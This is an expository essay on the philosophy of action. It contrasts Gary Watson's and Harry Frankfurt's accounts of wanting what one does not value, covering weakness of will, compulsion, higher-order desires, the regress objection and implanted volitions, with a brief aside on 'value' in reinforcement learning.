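# Desiring and Valuing: Watson, Frankfurt and Wants a Person Does Not Endorse

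## Wanting what one does not value

In the philosophy of action, desiring something and valuing it are different attitudes. A desire, or want, is any state that disposes an agent to try to get something, whatever the agent thinks of its worth. To value something is to hold it to be worth having or doing. Most of the time people want what they value, and they use the word "want" for both. But people sometimes act on a desire for something in which they see no worth. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson shaped the modern debate about such cases. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt explained them by the wants people have about their own wants. Watson replied in *Free Agency* (1975) that a person's values matter more, and that they are a source of motivation in their own right. Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) contains both essays.

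### Two gaps between desire and value

Watson's first examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Watson holds that they want to do these things but place no value at all on the drowning or the injury. Decision theorists picture deliberation as a table that gives each outcome a number for its desirability. According to Watson, the drowning has no positive number in the mother's table, not even a small one that is outweighed by her love for the child.

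Both of these desires are sudden impulses, so Watson adds one that lasts and that the person can explain. A man believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and a sign of his corrupt nature. Watson contrasts him with a celibate who has decided that abstinence will make for the most fulfilling life. The test is whether the man himself thinks he loses anything by abstaining. The celibate thinks he does, though perhaps only a little, because he sees some value in sex and more in going without. The first man thinks he loses nothing, because to him the fact that he is inclined toward sex does not count in its favor even slightly.

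One might object that an unsatisfied desire is unpleasant and distracting, so anyone who has one has at least some reason to satisfy it. Watson grants this, but notes that it is only a reason to be rid of the desire, and a tranquilizer or a cold shower would do that as well as the thing desired. He is less sure what to say about pleasure, since even the man with the devil theory would seem to have to admit that indulgence would be pleasant, "and surely that is something." Watson tentatively replies that indulgence may bring no pleasure to someone so anxious about it, and that pleasure is not obviously good whatever one takes pleasure in. He concedes that, passing impulses aside, desires for things with nothing to recommend them may be rare.

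His case does not depend on them, because desire and value can also differ in degree. A person may value what he wants and yet want it more strongly than he thinks its value warrants. August Gorman, a philosopher who works on agency, gives an everyday example in *What is the Difference Between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?* A student knows that she should study for her final exam, but she really wants to go to a party that night, and she goes. Nothing suggests that she thinks parties are worthless. She ranks this one below studying but is more strongly motivated to go to it. Nearness is a common cause of such mismatches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reports the philosopher Alfred Mele's point that a reward that seems close at hand can motivate a person more strongly than his considered estimate of its value would justify.

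What the student "most wanted" can mean either the object of her strongest desire, which was the party, or the option she ranked highest, which was studying. The notion of strength is the less clear of the two. As Watson observes, if the strongest desire is by definition the one a person acts on, then saying that she went to the party because that desire was strongest explains nothing. To explain her choice, strength would need some measure besides the outcome. The two meanings are still distinct, since the student can correctly report that she ranks studying higher even as she leaves for the party.

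### How an intentional act can be unfree

The two meanings matter because of an old account of freedom, on which a person is free to the extent that he can do or get what he wants. This account has long appealed to compatibilists, who hold that people can be free and responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. But it seems to make every intentional act free. Someone who steals a watch on purpose wanted, in some sense, to steal it, and he was able to, since he did. By this account he acted freely, even if he is a kleptomaniac who hates what he is doing.

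Isaiah Berlin raised a version of this objection against the compatibilists. If determinism is true, he asked, what reason could there be to hold ordinary people responsible that would not apply equally to kleptomaniacs and dipsomaniacs? Watson answers that a kleptomaniac's stealing seems unfree because his urges operate independently of anything he judges worth doing. Those urges might arise at random, with no determining cause, and his stealing would be no freer. Watson can therefore keep the old account. The kleptomaniac gets what he most strongly desires, but his own motivation prevents him from getting what he most values.

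Frankfurt starts from the same puzzle. He agrees that doing what one wants is part of acting freely, but notes that an animal can be free to run wherever it wants without having free will. His main example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict takes the drug because he himself wants to, but also against his will. Frankfurt's theory of wants about wants is meant to resolve this apparent contradiction.

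The puzzle depends on using "want" very broadly. For Watson, a want is virtually any motivational factor that might help explain an intentional action. Frankfurt allows that someone may want to do a thing while feeling nothing about it, while believing that he does not want to do it, or even when he would rather die than do it. Many philosophers define desire in terms of behavior. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) treats as the most widely held, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The reference to belief keeps the definition from counting every tendency as a desire. A woman who stutters has a tendency to stutter, but she does not take steps that she thinks will produce stuttering. The definition still covers some odd cases. If a nervous tennis player believes that serving in a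 certain way will produce a double fault, that belief may cause him to serve that way, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the fault.

In conversation, people often use "want" in a narrower sense. The philosopher Chris Heathwood separates the two senses in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019). In the behavioral sense, a person wants anything he is disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get. In the narrower sense, he wants only what he finds genuinely appealing. In an example from *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, most people "want" to go to the dentist only in the behavioral sense. The narrower sense would make the puzzle about freedom too easy, since many intentional acts don't appeal to the person who performs them.

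Appeal is also distinct from value. Heathwood describes a smoker who has resolved to quit and who craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month without giving in. Cigarettes appeal to him intensely and abstaining is a misery, but he sees good reason to abstain. The squash player, too, is presumably drawn to the idea of hitting his opponent. A desire can also move someone without its object appealing to him. Warren Quinn, in a case that Heathwood discusses, imagined a man in a strange state that simply disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. The man need not enjoy the sound or see any point in turning the radios on. If that state is a desire, which is hard to deny on the broad definition, then a person can desire something that neither appeals to him nor seems valuable to him.

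### Weakness of will and compulsion

Philosophers call acting freely against one's own judgment of what it would be best to do weakness of will, or akrasia. *Weakness of the Will*, an encyclopedia article, explains that the Greek word combines a negative prefix with *kratos*, "power," meaning power over oneself. Most later writers start from Donald Davidson's definition, on which an agent acts akratically if he does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to him, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

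Plato's Socrates denied that anyone willingly does what he judges to be worse, and two plausible principles seem to prove him right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's versions of them. The first is that if someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes himself free to do either, then he will intentionally do *a* if he intentionally does either. The second is that if he judges it better to do *a* than *b*, he wants to do *a* more. Together they imply that if someone believes himself free to do either, he will not intentionally do the one he judges to be worse.

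Watson's distinction suggests that the argument goes wrong by using "wants more" in two senses. In the first principle it refers to strength, since it predicts what the person will do. In the second it most plausibly refers to rank. If it means strength in both places, the student on her way to the party is a counterexample to the second principle, and if it means rank in both, she is a counterexample to the first. Davidson kept both principles and argued that a judgment that *a* is better "all things considered" is still relative to a body of reasons. A person can make it without concluding outright that *a* is better, much as a detective may see that the evidence points to one suspect without yet concluding that the suspect did it. Critics objected that this does not cover every case. Michael Bratman described a man, well into a bottle of wine, who says flatly that it would be best to abstain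 and that he is drinking anyway. He seems to have concluded outright that abstaining is better.

Compulsion resembles akrasia from the outside, since in both cases a person does one thing while judging another to be better. Yet people generally blame the student for going to the party and do not blame someone with a true compulsion. The usual explanation is that the student could have resisted. A. J. Ayer said that a kleptomaniac, unlike an ordinary thief, would steal no matter what he resolved to do. Giving in to temptation need not involve any such loss of control. J. L. Austin remarked that people often succumb "with calm and even with finesse." He imagined himself at a college dinner, taking two portions of an ice cream dessert cut to give each diner one, without snatching them or wolfing them down.

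Resistibility does not easily explain the difference between weakness of will and compulsion. A person who fails to resist an urge does the same thing as one who could not have resisted it, and it is hard to say what the ability to resist consists in when the person did not use it. Watson came to doubt that weak-willed people have this ability. *Weakness and compulsion*, a later paper written partly in reply to him, reports his claim that akratic agents lack control in the same sense as compulsive ones but are still responsible. The paper defends the common view that compulsion excuses people to the extent that they cannot choose what they do. Watson had already conceded in a 1975 footnote that the distinction between desiring and valuing, though necessary for understanding akrasia, does not by itself distinguish akrasia from compulsion.

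Gorman distinguishes weakness of will from compulsion by the person's attitude to the desire. On reflection at that moment, a weak-willed person would give at least some weight to acting on the desire for a purpose other than making it go away, while a compulsive person would give none. For example, someone with Tourette syndrome who feels an urge to shout a slur, but has no hostility toward the people it insults, may shout it purely for relief and see nothing else in favor of saying it. This distinction comes close to Watson's two gaps, since the compulsive person places no value on the object of the desire and the weak-willed person places some value on it, but not enough.

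The match is not exact, because Gorman's "weight" depends on what the person wants in the heat of the moment, not on what she judges to be good. A frustrated tennis player who throws her racquet is weak-willed on this view, even if she would see nothing worthwhile in it once calm. Watson's squash player would probably have been weak-willed too if he had swung at his opponent, even though he assigned the blow no value. The view has drawbacks. It can class an easily resisted itch as a compulsion, and it makes a drinker with an overwhelming urge merely weak-willed if a slight wish to relax also moves him. Still, it captures the student's stake in the party, which resistibility leaves out.

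Clinical cases are not always clear examples of wanting what one does not value. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keeps going back to check the oven may believe that she is preventing a fire. If so, she values the checking, and her problem lies in the belief. Similarly, addiction can involve a desire that the addict disowns, but it can also be a way of coping with distress.

### Reward, predicted value and policy

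Research on brains and artificial systems describes motivation in the terms of reinforcement learning. The computing society ACM (2025) defines reinforcement learning as learning to behave more successfully from rewards, which are signals about the quality of one's behavior. A learner tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, a rule that links each situation to an action or to probabilities of different actions. Many learners also estimate the value of each situation, which is the total reward they can expect from there on. A situation that brings no reward now can still have a high value because of the rewards that usually follow it.

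The estimate is useful in chess, where a program rewarded only for winning would learn little about any single move. So the program predicts its chance of winning at every step, and a rise in the prediction serves as an immediate reward for the move that caused it. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts how neuroscientists found that the brain chemical dopamine behaves in a similar way. Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train chatbots, guided by human feedback about what people expect of them.

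The word "value" has a different meaning in reinforcement learning, where it is a forecast of reward based on the learner's experience. A chess program can forecast reward very well whether or not it holds winning to be worth anything. Artificial systems may still value things, but a learned value estimate is not enough to show that they do.

Neuroscientists have found a pull toward rewards that depends on dopamine and that cues can trigger. They call it incentive salience, or "wanting" in quotation marks. One question is whether this is desire without valuing, of the kind Watson described. Another is what would distinguish desiring from valuing in an artificial system, and what experiments on trained language models show about it. Behavior alone will not easily answer the second question, because Watson's difficulty with people applies here too. To value a thing is in part to want it, so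 both attitudes dispose an agent to try to get it.

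## Frankfurt's account: wants about one's own wants

Frankfurt uses the addict who hates his addiction as one example in a longer argument about what it takes to be a person. P. F. Strawson had applied the word "person" to anything with both mental and bodily properties. Frankfurt objected that philosophers need the word for what people find most important and most troubling about themselves. His criteria do not mention species, so a member of another species could meet them and some human beings might not. In his view, persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills, which he describes in terms of desires at different levels.

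### Desires, volitions and wantons

A first-order desire is a desire to do something or to refrain from doing it. A person has many of these at once, and some never lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act, or would if he acted. A will in this sense differs from an intention. If a man fully intends to spend the evening working but watches television because his desire to work turns out to be weaker, his will that evening is the desire to watch television.

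A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving is like, so he wants to want the drug. He wants to feel an actual pull toward taking it, not just the sensations that go with craving. But he has no wish to take it, and he might sensibly lock the drug away beforehand so that he cannot give in. Watson points out that the physician specifically wants a desire that comes from addiction, because ordinary curiosity about heroin would not teach him what his patients feel.

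Another man might want to be moved to act by his desire to concentrate on his work. He can want this only if he already has that desire, whereas the physician need not have any desire for the drug yet. Frankfurt calls the worker's attitude, wanting a particular desire to be one's will, a second-order volition. The physician has a second-order desire that is not a volition, because he doesn't want the craving to move him to act.

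The difference matters because only second-order volitions make someone a person on this account. Frankfurt calls an agent with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton." He counts all very young children and all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, and he thinks adults sometimes act wantonly. An agent whose only second-order desires were like the physician's would also be a wanton, although Frankfurt admits in a footnote that this label is somewhat arbitrary, since the agent would be quite unlike an animal.

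A wanton can put off satisfying a desire and reason carefully about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it. A person, by contrast, has second-order volitions, but may form them capriciously, and they need not express any moral view. Frankfurt says that they are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. So a person can want a desire to prevail without thinking its object worth having, and having a second-order volition is not enough for valuing in Watson's sense.

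### Three addicts

Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do. Frankfurt defines freedom of the will by analogy, as the freedom to have the will one wants. Either can exist without the other. A roaming animal has only freedom of action, while a prisoner who doesn't know his door is locked can form his will as freely as before. Frankfurt applies the definition to three addicts who have the same physiological condition and can't resist their craving.

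The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay off it. At the second level, he wants the desire to stay off it to be his will, but he always acts on the desire for the drug. His will is therefore not the one he wants, so it is not free, and in this sense he takes the drug against his will. Both desires are his in a literal sense, but by siding with one, which Frankfurt calls identification, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt also holds that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he did it freely. The unwilling addict does not take the drug freely, so on this view he is not responsible for taking it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also thinks he is not responsible.

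The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting first-order desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks it would be misleading to call him neutral, because that suggests he has found the two desires equally acceptable. He neither wants the will he has nor would rather be without it, so he lacks free will "by default." He does not seem to be responsible either. In the two lectures of *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt makes higher-order attitudes toward oneself fundamental to being a responsible person, which excludes the wanton addict along with animals and small children.

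The willing addict is delighted with his condition. He wants the drug, wants that desire to move him, and would try to renew it if it began to fade. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Frankfurt still says that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will. The craving moves him both because of his physiology and because he wants it to, and because of this second reason he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

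That verdict relies on a thesis Frankfurt had defended two years earlier, that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided doing. In Frankfurt's first examples, as P. S. Greenspan describes them, someone acts on a decision made for his own reasons, but causes he knows nothing about would have made him act the same way anyway. The willing addict is similar, because his addiction guarantees that he will take the drug but is not the only explanation of why he takes it.

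Christian Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, objects that Frankfurt doesn't clearly separate two ideas of freedom: the power to have had a different will, and having the will one wants. The willing addict has only the second. Rostbøll finds it hard to see the addict as free, because he may have come to endorse the craving only after finding that he could not resist it. Frankfurt stipulates that the addict would restore the craving if it began to fade, but this rules out Rostbøll's possibility only if the addict's enthusiasm would outlast the craving. If the addiction also produces the enthusiasm, both might fade together.

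### Watson's regress objection

All three verdicts depend on the assumption that a second-order volition represents the person in a way that a first-order desire does not. Watson asked why it should. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so an agent might be a wanton about it too. Suppose the unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but also wants the craving to win, because he is attached to an image of himself as reckless. If he does not care which of these second-order wants prevails, he is in the wanton addict's position one level up. Adding the second level only increases the number of contenders, in Watson's phrase, without giving any of them a special place. A third-order desire could break the tie, but the same question would arise about that desire and about every higher-order desire after it.

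Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971, when he wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. He also conceded that an unresolved conflict among second-order desires can leave someone with no second-order volition and, if severe enough, destroy him as a person. But he thought the series could end without an arbitrary cutoff. When a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, he can dismiss the question of whether he wants to want that. Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether the commitment is said to implicitly create an endless series of confirming desires or to make further questions pointless.

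Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If a commitment is "decisive" just because the person refuses to review it at a higher level, then the stopping point is arbitrary. If decisiveness is something more, then it makes the desire the person's own, whatever the desire's order. Watson then asks why a person must commit himself to a desire rather than directly to a course of action. People usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, and their answer also gives them a reason to want the corresponding desire to prevail. On this view, second-order volitions exist but are by-products. Watson develops the idea in his own theory, which treats values as a separate source of motivation.

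Christopher Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, agrees that Frankfurt's solution looks makeshift. He also doubts that a commitment leaves room for the freedom Frankfurt wanted to explain if it is so complete that the person can no longer question it.

Bas Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, distinguishes two parts of the objection. The first is the question of what ends the regress of higher-order desires. The second is why a desire should have more authority because it is about another desire. An answer to the first need not answer the second. If a person falls asleep partway through forming the series, the series ends, but nobody would say that this gives his last desire authority.

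### Decisive commitment and the checked sum

Frankfurt's first full reply came in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987). He granted that a desire does not gain authority merely by being higher-order and, as Peeters reports, called his earlier talk of decisive commitment "terribly obscure." To clarify it, he compared a person reflecting on his desires with someone doing arithmetic. The person could check a sum, check the check, and continue forever. Stopping out of boredom would be arbitrary, but he might instead stop because he is sure of the result and expects any further accurate check to confirm it. Rostbøll quotes Frankfurt's resulting definition, that a commitment is decisive if and only if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind. The commitment "resounds" endlessly only in the sense that he expects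 endless confirmation.

This is a good answer to the charge that any stopping point must be arbitrary, but it does less to explain authority. A sum has a correct answer regardless of how confident anyone feels, and recalculating can catch a mistake. It is less clear what a second look at one's desires would check. If the question is whether the thing desired is worth pursuing, the person's confidence rests on a judgment of value, which Watson said was fundamental. If the question is only whether he would go on wanting to have the desire, his confidence is a forecast of his own future wants. Even a perfectly accurate forecast gives no reason to treat those wants as more his own than the ones they oppose. Rostbøll takes a related complaint from the philosopher Richard Double, who observed that grossly irrational people can be entirely decisive.

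In the same essay Frankfurt gave decisions a larger role than ending an inquiry. By deciding on a desire, he said, a person makes it fully his own and to that extent "constitutes himself." In his earlier example of what this involves, a man wants to compliment an acquaintance on some achievement and notices in himself a jealous desire to injure him. If he identifies with the first desire, the jealous desire remains, but the conflict is now between him and that desire rather than between two of his desires.

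Some critics suspect that a person who does this is deceiving himself. Peeters suggests that the jealous man may side with his kinder desire because he wants others, and himself, to think well of him, and so identify with a flattering picture of himself. The philosopher David Velleman compared Frankfurt's view with Freud's case of the Rat Man, a patient who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Velleman's reading, the patient became ill because he tried to dissociate himself from one of these feelings, as Frankfurt recommends, and not because he had mixed feelings.

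Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, whereas a person can identify with a rival desire without hiding the first. The reply is fair but limited, since a man can be fully aware of his spite and still be wrong to think it is no part of him. Frankfurt also blurred the contrast in his 2005 lectures, where he described the rejection of unacceptable desires as a psychic immune response that may operate without the person's awareness and that sets up "barriers of repression and inhibition."

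Frankfurt gave up the emphasis on decision for a different reason. People can make decisions they do not identify with, a point Rostbøll credits to Michael Bratman. A decision is another event in a person's mind, and the person can be estranged from it much as from a desire, so Watson's question about second-order volitions applies to decisions too.

### Satisfaction as the absence of any tendency to change

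In *The Faintest Passion* (1992) Frankfurt tried to end the regress by now requiring only that the person be satisfied with his higher-order desire. Satisfaction is a state of the whole psychic system rather than an act or attitude, and Peeters quotes Frankfurt's definition of it as "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition." A satisfied person need not have concluded that his desires are the right ones. He may even know that he could improve his condition without giving anything up, and have no interest in doing so. Because satisfaction is only an absence, it adds no further desire to ask about, so the regress cannot start.

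Rostbøll objects that Frankfurt's account of satisfaction makes the satisfied person look like a wanton. Frankfurt defined the wanton as someone who does not care about his will, and he describes the satisfied person as someone who does not care whether his condition could be better. The satisfied person still differs from the wanton in having a second-order volition, so the two are alike only at the top of the hierarchy. But that is where Watson had located the problem. He granted that people have second-order volitions, and asked what would prevent them from being wanton about those.

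Frankfurt anticipated the comparison and added a condition. The absence of any urge to change must be reflective, coming from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with him. Rostbøll doubts that this condition solves the problem. If satisfaction involves no judgment about whether change would be desirable, it does not distinguish the person from a wanton. If it depends on evaluating his own state, then he is taking a stance on his higher-order desires, and one can ask what authority that stance has too. A defender of Frankfurt could perhaps say that the person evaluates first and the satisfaction is what remains, just as the person in the arithmetic example checks first and then rests content. But that would make the evaluation the source of the authority.

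A simpler worry is that a person may have no tendency to change because he is exhausted or has given up. An addict who once struggled and has since stopped caring might count as satisfied under this definition, but few people would say he had made the craving his own. Frankfurt seems willing to accept part of this. In the 2005 lectures he says that people can take responsibility for their desires with "welcoming approval" or "in weary resignation," and that both are forms of consent. But it is hard to say how resigned consent differs from the state of someone whom a desire has simply worn down.

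### Caring and love

Frankfurt's later work relies less on the bare notion of wanting. A review of his *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as calling that notion "heavily overburdened, and a bit limp," and lists what he added to it: what people care about, what is important to them, and what they love. Someone who cares about a thing is invested in it over time, and many of his day-to-day wants are for its sake.

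In the 2005 lectures Frankfurt considers a man who loves his son but suddenly has a desire to kill him, which fills him with revulsion. Frankfurt insists that the desire is real, but denies that the man "really" wants to kill his son. In 1971 he had used "want" and "desire" interchangeably, so both his vocabulary and his emphasis have changed. He also denies that the man has even a weak reason to act on the desire. He says that a person has to decide whether to accept or reject a desire. Accepting it means giving its satisfaction some place in the order of his preferences, however low, while rejecting it means giving it no place at all. If a rejected desire overpowers him anyway, Frankfurt thinks it rules him like a tyrant, without legitimate authority.

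This is very close to Watson's account of the mother with the urge to drown her child. The two philosophers now agree that a desire can be powerful and still count for nothing in deliberation, but they disagree about what makes a desire count. For Watson, it is the person's judgment that the thing desired is good. Frankfurt traces the authority of practical reason to love, which he understands as a condition of the will made up of desires, intentions and commitments.

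Teresa Enríquez (2017), in *Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity*, describes Frankfurt's account as moving away from voluntary control as it developed. Frankfurt began with acts of identification that a person can perform at will and ended with "volitional necessities," cases in which someone cannot bring himself to act against what he cares about. A parent, for example, does not decide to love a child and cannot stop on request. The regress of higher-order questions ends there because the parent has nothing left to decide, so the stopping point is not an arbitrary choice. This approach gains support from Scanlon's point that a desire may be truly part of someone because of its role in his life, or its relation to his other desires, even if he did not freely adopt it.

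But an addict cannot stop craving at will either, and his craving may organize his life as thoroughly as a parent's love does. Frankfurt has to explain why the parent's necessity expresses who he is while the addict's defeats him. He answers that the necessities of love are self-imposed. The parent does not want to be rid of the love, while the unwilling addict would give up the craving if he could. That difference is plausible, but it lies in what each person wants about his own wants. The idea of caring keeps the second-order attitude from Frankfurt's 1971 account but makes it deeper and more lasting. Bennett Helm argues in *Freedom of the Heart* that it also leaves out the freedom to change what one cares about, which he considers part of being a person.

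### Implanted volitions

Frankfurt's conditions concern how a person's desires relate to one another, not where they came from. Suppose a drug dealer has a surgeon implant in a man's brain both a craving for the drug and the wish to be moved by that craving. The man is satisfied with the result. He meets the same conditions as the willing addict, so on Frankfurt's account he takes the drug freely. Yet the will he is acting on seems to be the dealer's.

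Frankfurt accepted much of this in advance. In the 1971 essay, he said that natural causes, chance or another agent might cause a person to have the will he wants. In a footnote, he imagines that someone has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He says that the addict and this other person may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. Either switch would have been enough to turn on the light, and each person is fully responsible for its going on.

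The comparison fits the dealer's victim less well than it fits a man whose craving comes from someone else but whose endorsement is his own. The people at the two switches act independently, whereas the victim endorses the craving because the dealer arranged for him to.

Frankfurt gives a more general answer in the 2005 lectures, in reply to Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He thinks that a person becomes responsible for his character by taking responsibility for it, whether or not he produced it. Frankfurt writes that "what counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves," not the story of how we got here. By the same principle, a man who gave himself a bad habit but now renounces it and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for its continuing or for what it makes him do. He remains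 responsible for having started it.

A good argument for ignoring a person's history is that nobody chooses his first desires or the standards by which he first judges them. If people were responsible only when they had produced their own volitions, no one would be responsible for anything. Parents also instill traits in their children on purpose, and the children can grow up to make those traits their own. But taking responsibility is itself a mental act, and the surgeon could implant a disposition to perform it, so Rostbøll holds that one also needs to know how a person came to be satisfied.

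He draws on five conditions that Double proposed for a choice to be under someone's reasoned control: self-knowledge, a motivation to examine one's desires critically, intelligence, the power to control one's own mental states, and being a single unified agent. These conditions mostly concern what a person can do now, so Frankfurt could adopt them without giving up his indifference to the past. They would also separate two versions of the dealer's victim. If the man cannot examine the implanted wish or get rid of it, he is not free, but if he can do both and keeps it on reflection, the case against calling it his own is much weaker. Watson has to answer the objection too, since a surgeon who could implant volitions could presumably implant values.

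## Watson's account: values as a separate source of motivation

Whether a surgeon could implant a value depends on what values are and how they motivate people. Watson approaches both questions through an old disagreement about whether reason can motivate. On the view he associates with David Hume, people use reason to find out what is true and what follows from what, but it supplies no motivation. On the view he associates with Plato, people also use reason to judge what is good, and anyone who judges a thing good already wants it to some extent. Watson admits the contrast is crude, and he takes from Plato only the claim that people have independent sources of motivation, one of which is their own judgment of what is worth doing.

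### Hume's reason and Plato's

Decision theory makes the difference easier to see. In the standard model, for each action available, a person multiplies the desirability of each possible outcome by the probability that the action would bring it about, then adds up the results. The rational choice is the action with the highest total. Suppose a cellist must choose between two auditions. She rates a place in the first orchestra at 10 and has a 30 percent chance of getting it. She rates a place in the second at 6 and has an 80 percent chance. If failure counts as zero, the first audition comes to 3 and the second to 4.8, so she should choose the second.

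For Hume, reason estimates the probabilities and does the multiplication. The 10 and the 6 come from the cellist's desires, and she could calculate just as well if what she wanted most was to burn down the concert hall. Watson allows that this kind of reasoning can produce new desires. If the cellist learns that the second orchestra will ask for a certain concerto, she may start wanting to practice it, but only because she already wanted the job. For Plato, reason also sets the 10 and the 6. The cellist may think about the two orchestras and conclude that one place is better, and that conclusion can give her a new motive.

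Watson thinks this disagreement reflects two different views of human psychology, not just a quarrel over the word "reason." On Plato's view, thinking something good is different from simply wanting it. Watson names the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry as someone who denied this. Perry held that anything a person takes an interest in thereby has value, and he counted every desire and aversion as an interest. On Perry's view, the squash player's urge is enough to give the blow some value. Watson concludes instead that a person can desire to do something without having any reason to do it, or even thinking that he has one.

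The man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations has them all the time, but he still sees nothing in their favor. This is a problem for a follower of Hume who replies that what Watson calls values are just calmer and longer-lasting desires. Watson needs another way to identify values, and he looks for it in the reason a person wants something.

### The two systems

Watson defines an agent's valuational system as the set of considerations that, together with the agent's factual beliefs and probability estimates, yields judgments about what to do in the circumstances, all things considered. To have such a system, an agent must rank states of affairs by their worth. The agent's motivational system is the set of considerations that move him to act. The two systems harmonize to the extent that whatever determines the agent's judgments about what to do also determines what he does.

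Some invented numbers show how the systems can produce different rankings of the same options. Suppose the cellist has three free evenings before her audition, with the same three options each evening. Her view of what the options are worth stays the same all week, but the strength of her motivation to pursue each one changes. Each evening, she does what she is most strongly motivated to do.

| Option | Worth | Strength on Monday | Strength on Tuesday | Strength on Wednesday |
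|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice the concerto | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Watch television | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Send a rival a cruel message | no entry | 1 | 1 | 9 |

On Monday she practices, and the two systems seem to be in harmony. On Tuesday she is tired and watches television. She sees some value in television, but her desire for it is out of proportion to that value. On Wednesday she hears that her rival has won a prize, and she sends the message, although she sees no value in sending it.

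Having no entry is different from having a low score. If she had given the message a 1, she would have some reason to send it on any evening when she had nothing better to do and would not be found out. Because it has no entry, she has no reason to send it even then.

A mismatch between the columns does not by itself make an action unfree. For Watson, a free agent has the capacity to translate values into action, and the cellist may have been able to turn off the television. Watson acknowledges that he has taken only the first step toward showing that people like the kleptomaniac are unable to do otherwise.

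Monday could be misleading too. Perhaps she practiced only because she dreads her father's disapproval, and would have practiced just as long if she had thought the audition pointless. The numbers would still match, but her opinion of the audition would have played no part in what she did.

### Where a want comes from

Watson insists that valuing and desiring do not differ in their content. A description of what someone wants does not show whether the want comes from his values. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wants to be well nourished, or because he expects to enjoy the meal. All three could be sources of the same desire, though they may not be fully independent, since he might not enjoy the meal if he had no appetite. Some words for desires, such as "craving", do indicate roughly where the desire comes from.

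Values therefore need not have noble objects. The squash player wants to injure his opponent but places no value on doing so. A man who lives by a code of honor might sincerely judge that an insult calls for a blow, and so value what the squash player only desires. The difference lies in why each man wants it and what role the want plays among his other desires and ends.

Appetites and passions are the clearest sources of desire outside a person's values. Hunger comes from the needs and state of the body, and anger and fear consist partly in spontaneous inclinations to attack or to flee. These inclinations arise and persist regardless of what the person judges to be good. Even a deliberately cultivated appetite can outlast the judgment that led someone to cultivate it, which Watson compares to jumping from an airplane. He treats emotions such as resentment as a mixed case because they involve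 beliefs and some sort of valuation. He suggests that this may be why Plato gave the soul a third part that is partly rational.

### How to tell that someone values a thing

If valuing and merely desiring differ in the source of the want, a person's behavior will often not reveal which is present. Valuing a thing partly involves wanting it, so a person who values something and a person who merely desires it are both disposed to pursue it. Watson concludes that the distinction will not be easy to draw in behavioral terms.

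The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a similar point against Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who freely acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as worthwhile. Piper replies in the chapter *The Problem of Moral Justification* that a person may feel contempt for his own goals, and for himself for pursuing them. He may also regard a goal neutrally, and be interested in the fact that he pursues it but not in the goal itself.

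Watson therefore looks to the agent's attitude toward the things they are disposed to pursue. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment," as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He concedes that it is something of a fiction to credit most people with a worked-out conception of the good or a coherent plan of life, but he thinks everyone has some fairly long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend.

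Sincerely professing a value is not enough either. If someone were never inclined to act on the value, even in appropriate circumstances, that would disconfirm his claim to hold it. If a man said he valued his friends' company but never felt any inclination to join them, despite free evenings and plenty of invitations, it would be hard to believe him. His claim would not be disconfirmed in this way if he often felt like going but was too lazy to go, because the requirement is only that he be inclined to act.

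Behavior can more easily count against a claim to value something than establish it. A complete lack of motivation is evidence that the person does not value the thing, but strong motivation could equally come from a craving. Whether a lack of motivation is evidence also depends on which circumstances count as appropriate. A man in a deep depression may feel no pull toward his friends, and it is not obvious whether he has stopped valuing them or the depression is hiding that he still does.

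### Appetites, passing moods and upbringing

Watson holds that people value some activities only because they have appetites, so he rejects a reading of his theory that divides a person into a judging self and a set of alien appetites. People value eating partly for the nourishment, but also because they enjoy it, and they would not enjoy it if they never got hungry. They value eating when food appeals to them, and do not think there is reason to eat regardless of what they feel like.

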